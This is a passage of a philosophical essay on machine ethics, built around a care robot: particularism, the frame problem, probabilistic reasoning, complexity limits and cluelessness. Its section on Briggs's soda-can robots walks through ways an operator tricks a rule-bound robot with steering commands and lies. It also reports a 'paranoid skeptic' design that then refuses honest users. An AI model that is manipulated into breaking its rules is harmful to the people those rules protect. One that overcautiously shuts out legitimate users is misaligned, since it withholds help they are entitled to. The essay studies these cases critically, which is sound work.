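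Jonathan Dancy goes beyond uncodifiability and also denies Ross's view that a broken promise always counts against an act. Someone can hold Ross's view and still accept that no formula determines how much the broken promise counts. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but a man who learns that she stole it from the library may have no reason at all to give it back to her. The pleasure an act causes usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's pleasure at a public hanging makes the event worse. Dancy concludes from holism that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, a position known as moral particularism.

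If he is right, MedEthEx's table of scores has a flaw that more data would not fix. The program can learn how much each duty weighs, but in its design, satisfying a duty never counts against an act. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear changes with the context, but that is not evidence for particularism. A follower of Ross will say that killing the bear always counts against the act, and that saving a child outweighs it.

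Defenders of principles have several replies. Roger Crisp argues that Dancy's examples state the reason incompletely. In his view, the full reason to return the book is that the man borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it, and that always counts in favor of returning it. Dancy answers that the lender's entitlement is a background condition that allows the borrowing to be a reason, not part of the reason itself. The distinction is plausible, but an engineer could write the condition into the rule either way.

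Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge raise a related but stronger objection. They accept holism but deny that particularism follows, because a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. For instance, pleasure might favour an act unless it is pleasure in another's suffering. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy has to show that the list of such conditions is endless, and examples alone can't show that. Kim and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, similarly say that a rule-based theory needn't apply one crude rule to everyone.

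Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that right acts must share a pattern, because people can learn to recognise them. Children meet a finite number of examples of right and wrong, and then apply the words to new cases in ways that others accept. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common except being right. Delphi's success on unfamiliar cases gives this some support, at least for the pattern in American crowdworkers' judgements. But it doesn't show that the pattern is short enough for anyone to state, and a particularist can accept that people and networks learn a pattern they never put into words.

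Brad Hooker (not the Hooker who devised the test propositions) argues that people need to predict one another, and that nobody could rely on a person who decided afresh each time whether a promise gave her any reason to keep it. Particularists reply that everyone knows people of good judgement who are perfectly reliable and have never written down a principle. But we trust such people because we have known them a long time and assume that someone who is decent at work will be much the same at home. Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts suggests that nobody can yet assume a language model will behave as consistently from one context to another.

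## How can it know the facts of the situation?

Even if the care robot has all the right norms, weighs them correctly and never makes a mistake in logic, it can still do the wrong thing if it starts from a false factual premise. If it mistakes the man's heart tablet for a vitamin, it will conclude that he can safely skip the dose and that it should keep his secret, and he may end up in hospital.

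In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, the computer scientist Gordon Briggs complained that his field had not yet directly addressed how a machine would learn the facts of a situation. The systems he surveyed were all designed on the assumption that the robot would already have the important details, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Briggs imagines a robot equipped with a perfect ethical reasoner in a sealed box. The robot would still have to turn its sensor readings into the descriptions that the box takes as input, and a mistake there could lead to unethical behaviour. MedEthEx also relied on a human to tell it how autonomous the patient's refusal was. Formal proofs don't solve the problem either. Engineers can prove that a robot will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle ahead, but they can't prove that it will detect every obstacle.

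*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) distinguishes mistakes of intention, which are about the agent's obligations, from instrumental mistakes, which come from false beliefs or a poor grasp of consequences. The distinction matters for repairs, because moral training could not have taught the robot what was in the tablet. It may also matter for blame. Most people wouldn't blame a nurse who badly harmed a patient by injecting him from a vial that someone else had mislabelled, if she had no way of knowing. One of the main debates in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* is whether blame for wrongdoing always requires awareness of it.

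### Physical, social and mental facts

The robot's norms determine which facts it has to look for, and there are roughly three kinds. The first kind is physical, such as where the tablet is, what it contains and whether the man is breathing normally. Cameras, labels and blood tests can establish many of these facts.

Social facts include promises, roles and ownership. The daughter may have legal authority over her father's medical care, or he may have promised her last month that he would always tell her when he missed a dose. The robot can't observe such facts with a camera, because they depend on what people said, signed or accepted, often long before it arrived. But people keep records of many of them, and the robot can often ask someone who was there.

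Mental facts include what people believe and intend, whether they consent, and whether they are competent to decide. They are usually the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe them directly and the same behaviour fits several of them. The man may push the tablet away because he has thought it over, because he feels sick, or because he thinks it is poison. He can also hide his reasons, and he may change his mind before the robot has finished working them out. Asking him helps only if he is honest and clear-headed, which may be exactly what the robot is trying to find out. (There are exceptions. It is easier to see that a screaming man is in pain than to see what his blood sugar is.)

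Consent is especially hard to establish because it depends on both the man's state of mind and his social situation. A nod isn't consent if he didn't understand the question, and it may not count if his daughter was standing over him. The robot could use the database of human needs that Moor proposed to infer that a man who turns his face away may be ashamed, tired or in pain, but it would still have to work out which.

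### Why the description is never complete

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, take a formal approach to what the robot would need to know. They begin with Arthur Prior, a logician who developed the logic of time. Prior wrote in 1949 that a person's true present obligation would follow automatically from two things, the actual situation and the relevant general moral rules. If D is a complete description of the situation, R is the set of rules and O(a) means that the agent ought to do a, his claim is that

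D, R ⊢ O(a)

where ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows logically from what stands on the left. But Prior added the condition "if complete knowledge of these were ever attainable", and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it never is. It would take a God's-eye view of everything that bears on the case.

The care robot concluded that it should not tell the daughter from four short premises, not from a complete description of the situation. But a further fact could easily change that conclusion, for example that her father has since rung her and told her himself. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows, so the four premises can't have entailed this one. Either the rules must list every exception and the robot must check that none applies, or its conclusion is provisional.

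D needs to contain only the relevant facts, but the robot would still have to know that it had left none of them out.

The description must also include what can still happen. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use a model in which time branches, so that an agent today may face two possible tomorrows. They write F(x)p for "p will be the case x days from now" and M for "it is possible that". One principle they consider, which they trace to Kant, is

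O F(x)p → M F(x)p

which means that an agent can be obliged to bring something about only if it is possible. They leave open exactly which principles of this kind to accept. If this one is right, the robot has no duty to ring the doctor tonight when the phone line is dead. It also follows that a robot that wrongly believed the line was dead would excuse itself from a duty it really had.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm recommend building robots for a restricted domain, with limited space and time and a limited set of people, objects and rules. This is sensible because a robot that serves one patient in one flat needs far fewer facts than one that roams a city. But they expect that there will always be special cases outside the intended domain. A fire next door or a caller who pretends to be the patient's daughter could take the care robot outside its domain, and the robot would have to notice this.

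*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much computation moral problems require. It argues that several difficulties together make a perfect moral machine impossible, including environments that change and that an agent can observe only in part. It advises developers to aim for the best result that limited resources allow. Humans face the same limits, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge, so incomplete knowledge alone doesn't disqualify a machine.

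### The frame problem

The problem of leaving out only what is irrelevant is known as the frame problem. The name originally referred to a narrower problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot has two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. It paints a red box blue and then moves it into the garden. Ordinary logic lets it conclude that the box is in the garden, but not that the box is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving the box changed its colour.

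The programmer could add a statement for every property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N statements, or almost 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical problem as more or less solved. Researchers developed logics in which things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

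Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how an agent can work out which of countless facts bear on a decision without examining them all. The best-known illustration is in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but failed to realise that the bomb would come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It is still deducing irrelevant implications, such as that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, when the bomb goes off. Their last model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but it also blows up, because it is still listing the thousands it should ignore.

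The care robot could fail in all these ways while the daughter waits on the phone. Like R1, it might know that the man has a heart condition and that he refused his tablet, but fail to connect the two facts. It can't rely on a fixed list of relevant facts, because almost anything may turn out to matter. For example, the colour of the curtains is normally irrelevant, but it becomes relevant if the man, who chose them, can no longer say what it is.

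Which facts matter depends on the context. If the call is about a confidence, the robot should attend to what the man asked for, and if it is about an emergency, to his pulse. But the robot has to recognise the context from features of the situation, and it has to select those features too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, in which each context needs a broader one to interpret it. People do stop somewhere, and they make mistakes, but as the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected, this doesn't explain how they choose where to stop.

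Moral cases make the problem worse in one respect, because a moral agent's concerns go beyond its task. Dennett's robots had a single goal, so a fact was relevant only if it affected the battery. But a robot on its way to make tea ought to notice that a visitor has collapsed in the hall. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe a related trade-off for agents with limited resources. Such an agent has to balance breadth, the range of beings whose interests it considers, against depth, the amount of inference it needs to work out how those interests interact. If the robot has a few seconds to answer the daughter, it can think carefully about her father or briefly about everybody the answer might affect.

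The frame problem gets much of its force from the assumption that a machine stores its knowledge as sentences and has to search through them. A language model doesn't work like that, so it is unlikely to get stuck as R2D1 did. But it can still overlook the fact that matters, as R1 did, and some philosophers argue that the frame problem arises for neural networks too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) puts the problem to language models as a written prompt. This is easier than facing the problem in a real room, because whoever describes a room in a few sentences has already left out nearly everything in it. A robot that looks at the room through a camera has to work out for itself what to ignore.

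### How to trick a robot that obeys its rule

Briggs shows how the frame problem and human dishonesty can make a robot fail even when its ethics are very simple. The robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans, and its only rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. It knows that the red tower belongs to someone who is away and that the operator owns all the others. The operator wants the red tower knocked down.

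The first model, M1, refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower. So the operator steers M1 in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with the destruction of a tower. The designers can add one, but the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Letting the robot throw things or repaint towers would add many more possibilities. Even if the designers covered them all, the robot might spend so much time checking for tricks that it got nothing else done. M1 fails partly because it doesn't foresee the consequences of its actions, but the later tricks work by giving the robot false information.

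GI-1, short for "gullible idiot", is not fooled by the steering trick but believes whatever the operator says. The operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green, so GI-1 knocks the tower down. GI-2 can test its own sensors and trusts them over what it is told. The operator tells it that the red tower's owner gave him the tower just before the experiment. GI-2 believes him, because its sensors can detect a tower's color but not its owner.

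The next model, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic". Once the operator has given an unethical order, the robot stops accepting anything he says as true. The dishonest operator gives up, but honest users complain that the robot has become useless. One of them had just forgotten which tower was which, but the robot no longer accepted explanations from that user.

Briggs concludes that the robot has to distinguish people who mean to do wrong from those who have made a mistake. He says it must establish that the operator knows the rule, realises that his command will destroy the forbidden tower, and still wants it carried out. If told to "go straight", the robot might point out that this would knock down the red tower. An operator who had made a mistake would probably apologise and withdraw the order, while one who insisted would reveal that he wanted the tower destroyed. To interpret either answer,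 the robot needs a model of the operator's beliefs and intentions.

This is a convincing case that a robot needs such a model if it takes orders or information from people. Briggs doesn't claim to have built one, and he recognises that the main difficulty is judging a person's honesty partly from that person's own statements. A liar can apologise and try something else. Briggs compares this to the problem doctors face with patients who may be inventing pain to get drugs. Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac had proposed that a system could form and test several hypotheses about such a speaker, including ignorance and ill intent.

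The robot can use a good model of the operator to judge when it needs to check a fact, and whether to check with him or with somebody else. It still couldn't learn from the model who owns the tower, because the operator might have misunderstood the owner and sincerely believe that the tower is his. The care robot also needs to judge whom to check with if the daughter says, "Dad told me I could always ask you about his tablets." She may be lying, she may be remembering an agreement that he has since withdrawn, or she may be right. The robot can tell her that it will ask him, without assuming any of these.

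### What to do with an unreliable alarm

The robot often has to act without knowing a patient's mental state. It should at least be able to represent its own ignorance, because "he isn't confused" and "nothing shows that he is confused" call for different behaviour. *Epistemic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2021) extends a formal treatment of knowledge to ethical decisions. In that treatment, an agent knows something only if it is true in every situation the agent could be in, as far as it can tell. By that standard the care robot will hardly ever know that a patient is lucid, so it also needs probabilities.

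Suppose it has a detector that listens to a patient's speech for signs of confusion. The detector is right 90% of the time about confused patients and 90% of the time about lucid ones, and 10% of patients are confused. Among 1,000 patients, one would expect these results:

| | Confused | Lucid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

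Only half of the 180 alarms are correct. The detector misjudges a small share of the lucid patients, but there are nine times as many of them. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

P(confused | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

A robot that treated "90% accurate" as "90% likely to be confused" would override many people who understood what they were refusing. The probability that a flagged patient is confused also depends on where the robot works. On a ward where half the patients are confused, the same alarm would be right 90% of the time it went off. Strictly, the robot needs the rate of confusion among patients who refuse their evening medicine, which may well be higher than 10%.

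The alarm still raises the probability of confusion from 10% to 50%, so the robot should look for more evidence. It could ask the man what the tablet is for and what might happen if he misses it. If this second check is also 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the detector's, failing it raises the probability to 90% and passing it lowers it to 10%. Independence is a large assumption, because a man whose hearing aid is out may fail both checks for the same reason. Competence also depends on the decision being made, so someone who has forgotten what day it is may still understand what insulin does.

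If doubt remains, what the robot should do depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that he is confused, H the harm of leaving a confused man to his refusal, and W the wrong done to a lucid man by overriding him. Intervening is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × W

With p at 50%, the robot should intervene whenever H is greater than W. H isn't greater than W for a vitamin tablet, so the robot should respect the refusal. For insulin, H could easily be greater, so the robot should get help. It can ring the nurse on duty, who already has access to his records, without telling his daughter anything. Putting numbers on H and W is a moral judgement that the detector can't make.

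### How reliable current systems are about plain facts

The detector's figures are invented. Models' grasp of plain facts has actually been measured, and the results are good but uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants, to show whether a model is right reliably or only some of the time.

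The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and for every family they got at least one answer right in four tries. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. So the models can usually do the task but sometimes fail anyway. Small errors adding up would account for much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. A care robot with the same 97% accuracy that had to establish 20 facts in an evening would have a 54% chance of making no mistakes.

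That is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. Their breakdown of the errors is more troubling for a robot, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture will mostly be reasoning from the misreading.

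Other recent tests also find problems with vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. *StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from an image. The largest group of errors came from perceiving or reconstructing the image wrongly, ahead of errors in the approach to reasoning. A robot using such a model might miss the tablet under the man's chair, believe he has swallowed it, and reason very well from that mistake. It could reduce the risk by counting the tablets left in the box, which is a better check than looking again at the same picture.

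A machine can also be wrong about whether its situation is real. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Like GI-1, Claude received false information from the people it was working for, although in this case nobody meant to deceive it.

The inequality for the confused patient applies here too. If the care robot treats a drill as a real emergency, it wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. If it wrongly decides that the man on the floor is an actor, he may die. So even a robot that is fairly sure it is in a test should behave as if the emergency were real.

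## How far does it have to foresee consequences?

The care robot had to forecast the effect of a missed dose because its rule about confidences has an exception for serious harm. Most rules depend on effects in a similar way. Even a robot whose only norm is "do not kill" has to predict whether the tablet it is about to give a man, on top of what he took at noon, will stop his heart. It doesn't have to predict whether he will enjoy his evening, but an act utilitarian robot would have to predict that and every other effect on anyone's well-being, however far in the future.

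Few moral theories demand that much foresight, but all of them demand some. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper made this point about one of Alan Winfield's robots, in comments that he quoted on Robohub. Any plausible theory, she wrote, has to pay at least some attention to consequences, even if it denies that they are all that matters. Honesty may look like an exception, but to avoid deceiving the daughter, the robot has to predict what she will take its words to mean. (How much risk of a death an absolute rule against killing allows is a separate question.)

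### Actual, foreseeable and expected consequences

An act's actual consequences are everything that happens because of it. Its foreseeable consequences are those that a careful agent with the same evidence could predict. If the man has an allergy that no test had picked up, his reaction is an actual consequence of giving him the tablet but not a foreseeable one. An effect can be foreseeable and still very unlikely. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, counts an improbable effect as foreseeable for decision-making if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. A stroke after a missed dose could be such an effect.

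Expected value combines how good or bad each outcome would be with how probable it is:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome. Suppose tonight's tablet was for the man's heart, and the robot can wait until morning or ring the night nurse. The bother of a needless call has a value of −1, and serious harm has a value of −100. The chance of serious harm is 2% without the call and 0.5% with it.

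| | Chance of serious harm | Expected harm | Cost of the call | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 2% | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ring the nurse | 0.5% | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

So the robot should ring. If both risks were half as large, the totals would be −1 and −1.25, and it should wait. The numbers are invented, but the right choice can depend on a difference of one percentage point, which few carers could estimate with confidence.

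It would be a mistake to judge the robot by actual consequences alone. On more than 98 nights in 100, the call will do no good, either because nothing was going to happen or because the nurse could not have prevented what happened. A robot that always rang in cases like this would nearly always turn out to have chosen the worse option, even though it was right to ring.

Greaves notes that the probabilities can be either the agent's own or those its evidence supports. The second is the better standard for a machine, because a robot with wildly wrong probabilities could consistently maximise expected value by its own figures and still endanger its patient.

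Expected value also treats a small chance of disaster as interchangeable with a large chance of inconvenience, and a designer may want something more cautious. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* mentions the alternative of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Switching to this rule would hardly affect the computing time but could change the moral verdict, as it does here. The man may come to harm even after the call, so the worst case is −101 if the robot rings and −100 if it waits. The robot would therefore let the nurse sleep, even though the rule is meant to be more cautious.

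### A robot that simulates before it acts

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot they built that predicts consequences by simulating them. Its "consequence engine", a model of itself and its surroundings, simulates each possible next act. The robot then gives the result a danger score for everyone involved, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

They explain the idea with a robot and a person who is walking towards a hole. If the robot turns left or stands still, it stays safe but the person falls in, giving danger scores of 0 for the robot and 10 for the person. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in and score 10. If it veers right, it bumps into the person at low speed before she reaches the hole, and both score 4. The robot's rule is to protect itself when all its options are equally safe for the person, and otherwise to choose the option least dangerous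 to her, so it veers right.

Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and could not detect the hole, which was a marked area of the floor. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of about 30 possible moves. Robot A repeated this twice a second.

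On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, A left its route in every run and drove close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which turned H away. Then the team added a second robot to save, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A rescued neither robot 14 times, one robot 16 times and both 3 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, introduced a video of one failure as an example of "really great dithering".

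A dithered because its engine rated the two dangers as equal, so it tried to save both and often reached neither. It did as well as it did only because the robots' starting positions and times varied slightly, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and A set off in that direction. Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

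In these 14 failures, the engine correctly predicted that both robots would fall in, so foresight was not really the problem. A had no reason to prefer one robot over the other and no disposition to stick with a choice once it had made one. Tossing a coin and keeping to the result would probably have saved more robots.

A's foresight was quite limited. An external tracking system supplied the position of everything, and the experimenters had programmed the layout into the simulation. A also predicted that H would continue in a straight line. H didn't move exactly that way, but A re-ran the simulation so often that the error shrank as A got closer. The care robot can use the same method for a man who is about to trip over a rug. The method is much less useful for predicting what his daughter will do next week, because the robot will already have told her by the time it can detect its error.

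### Why a machine can't check every future

Winfield's engine is fast because it tries one act at a time and predicts a single result for each. Planning a whole evening requires considering sequences of acts. Suppose the care robot has five possible acts at every step, and each act can turn out in three ways. That makes 15 branches per step, 225 paths after two steps, and about 577 billion (15¹⁰) after ten. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need nearly a week for ten steps and about four years for twelve.

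Many of these paths lead to the same situation, so the robot doesn't have to check each path separately. If only 1,000 different situations can arise, it can start from the last step and work backwards, finding the best act in each situation. This takes roughly 1,000 × 15 × 10 = 150,000 calculations, which a computer can do quickly.

The shortcut works only if what happens next depends on the present situation and not on how it came about, which is called the Markov property. A position in a board game comes close to having this property. A situation in the man's flat has it only if its description includes whatever still matters about the past, such as what the robot promised him, whether it has apologised, and what he agreed to last month. Each such fact multiplies the number of situations, so twenty yes-or-no facts turn 1,000 situations into about a billion.

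### What the complexity results show

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* examines how fast the computation required grows in general. It first assumes that the agent can consult an oracle, which instantly reports how good any plan would be. If the agent must choose one of n possible acts, it consults the oracle n times. If it may combine acts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, and if the order matters too, the number grows roughly as n! (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). Ten acts make 1,023 combinations but nearly ten million ordered plans. The order often matters morally. For example, asking the man's permission before telling his daughter is quite different from asking him afterwards.

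Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. By this standard, choosing the best combination is intractable even with an oracle. Without one, the agent also has to work out the probabilities. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events depend on which. Calculating the probabilities in an arbitrary network, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for such problems.

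Following rules can take less computation than weighing consequences, but it depends on the rule. The survey cites work by Felix Lindner and colleagues on judging whether a plan is morally permissible. They found that checking whether the acts themselves are allowed takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. A utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists think is harder than anything in NP. Principles about avoiding harm are co-NP-complete, which is also intractable as far as anyone knows. So a designer who replaces "do the most good" with "do no harm" still faces much of the difficulty of prediction.

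These results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method is likely to succeed on every network, but one could still work well on the networks a robot actually meets. Even exact calculation is fast when each event depends only on the one before it. A good approximation is also fast to compute if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values near 0. But the world may not satisfy these conditions. The second is a particular problem for a carer, because some of the effects that matter most, such as a fatal reaction to a common drug, have probabilities very near 0.

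Some problems are intractable in general, even if an approximate answer is enough. The survey gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. Dividing the babysitters' attention to minimise mischief belongs to a class of problems that researchers have proved to be this hard. Kindergartens still manage because parents don't demand a schedule guaranteed to be close to the best possible one.

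The results therefore count against any promise that a machine will always find the best act or come close to it, but a machine could still choose well in nearly all the cases it will meet. The survey says its analysis may have limited relevance to many real systems, such as self-driving cars. Stenseke, who wrote the survey, adds in *How to build nice robots* (2025) that no human mind seems able to solve intractable problems either.

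Many utilitarians accepted something like this long before computers. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as the standard for judging whether an act is right, not as a procedure to follow before each act. On that view, a utilitarian robot may follow rules of thumb. Somebody still has to find out which rules tend to have good effects, but designers can do that over months, with data from many patients, so the robot doesn't have to do it while the phone is ringing.

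### Turing's halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, draws a much stronger conclusion from a different mathematical result. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti applies this to explicit ethical agents that infer their principles from data. Such an agent must check whether a new act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with all the agent's earlier commitments. He argues that, by Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish in advance that this check will always finish.

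In Passamonti's example, a military drone is about to strike enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target. The drone starts to reconsider but never finishes, so it carries on with the strike by default and kills the civilians without having decided to. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation and in time. Since nobody can be absolutely certain that the drone will always do so, he concludes that it is not a moral agent.

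Turing's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that no single method can determine whether any given program will stop, but engineers can still prove that a particular program does. Winfield's engine tries about 30 moves and stops. A typical language model also stops, because it performs a limited number of operations for each word or part of a word, and its developers can limit the length of its output. So the argument has little force against learned systems, which are the ones Passamonti has in mind. Engineers can also add a timer, so that a drone that has not decided within two seconds calls off the strike. A timer doesn't make the decision a good one, but it prevents an unfinished calculation from killing anybody. In the example, the strike went ahead because someone had designed the drone to continue unless it decided otherwise.

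Passamonti also requires a guarantee that a machine will reach a decision, which no human could provide. He writes that a human operator would always decide, even if the decision were to continue. But people freeze, or argue until it is too late, and nobody can prove beforehand that a particular officer won't. If moral agency required absolute certainty of reaching a decision, no human would be a moral agent. A defender of the argument might say that the theorem doesn't apply to people because they are not Turing machines, but even if that is true, it doesn't guarantee that they will reach a decision.

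It is still reasonable to expect a machine to decide before it is too late. Ensuring that the program stops is only a small part of meeting that requirement. Robot A made a new decision twice a second, and it saved nobody in 14 of its 33 runs.

### Forecasts over weeks and months

A care robot's choices about confidences and family quarrels have most of their effects over weeks or months. Researchers can measure how well AI systems predict events on this scale by asking them for forecasts and waiting for the outcomes, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025 it reported that the best language model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, scored 0.081. The score is a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and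 the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

This is strong evidence that machines can forecast public events nearly as well as the best human forecasters. It is weaker evidence that they can foresee the effects of their own acts, partly because test questions tend to concern subjects with plenty of news and data, such as elections and prices. A machine's own acts may affect private matters that the news doesn't cover, such as how a man gets on with his daughter.

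Predicting what will happen is a different task from predicting what would happen if one acted differently. Suppose that care robots ring the nurse mainly when a patient looks ill. Out of 1,000 patients, they ring for 100, of whom 20 end up in hospital. Of the other 900, only 18 do. A forecaster who hears that a robot has rung can accurately put the patient's chance of hospital at 20%, ten times the figure for the rest. But a robot that used the same figures to decide whether to ring would wrongly conclude that ringing puts people in hospital. In the formula for expected value, P(o | a) therefore has to mean the probability of outcome o if the robot does a, not the frequency of o among cases where robots have done a.

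Such mistakes are also hard to correct from experience. If a robot calls the nurse and the man is fine in the morning, nobody can tell whether he would have been fine without the call. To find out, researchers would have to compare many similar patients, ideally choosing at random which of them got a call. A test of forecasting on public events can't replace that comparison, because it only checks predictions against what actually happened.

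### Effects that nobody can trace

An act utilitarian can't ignore effects just because nobody can forecast them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this leaves consequentialists with no idea what they ought to do. For example, someone who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago might have saved a distant ancestor of Hitler. The rescue would have seemed obviously good, but it would have had catastrophic consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

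Greaves shows that ordinary acts have the same problem. If someone helps an old lady across the road, both will be in slightly different places for the rest of the day. They will delay some people and hurry others by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that night, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, does different things, and alters the timing of other conceptions. The differences between the lives of these children matter far more than whether the old lady crossed the road safely.

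This example suggests that the effects multiply over time rather than fade. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk. Suppose that each of n independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The average total is zero, but the typical distance from zero grows with √n. After 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, which easily outweighs a single unit of foreseeable benefit. She concludes that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another.

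Expected value offers a way out. Take two acts, A₁ and A₂, and two possible distant futures, E₁ and E₂, one with a murderous dictator and one without. Perhaps A₁ would lead to E₁ and A₂ to E₂, or perhaps it is the other way round. An agent with no reason to favour either story should give both the same probability, p. The two stories then contribute

p × [V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + p × [V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0

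to the difference in expected value between the acts. If this holds for all the untraceable effects, only the foreseeable ones make a difference to the decision.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. In its general form, the principle gives contradictory answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false, but replies that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics and everyday reasoning depend on it. She thinks it clearly applies to the old lady, because every story in which helping her leads to a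 dictator has an equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does.

This reply seems right for such cases, but Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Handing out mosquito nets saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of future populations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

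Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position should have a set of probability estimates instead of one. Giving to the charity has the higher expected value on some of these estimates but not on others. A liberal rule permits any act that no alternative beats on every estimate in the set, so the person may give or not give. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative beats it on any estimate. That rules out both giving and not giving, so a machine that followed this rule would have no permitted option.

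Other philosophers deny that cluelessness counts against consequentialism in particular. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world. Alan Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is much more critical of theories on which actual consequences decide what is right, but thinks their problems quickly spread to other moral theories. Greaves agrees that cluelessness affects any theory that gives consequences some weight. So the care robot can't escape cluelessness by following rules if one of those rules is to prevent harm.

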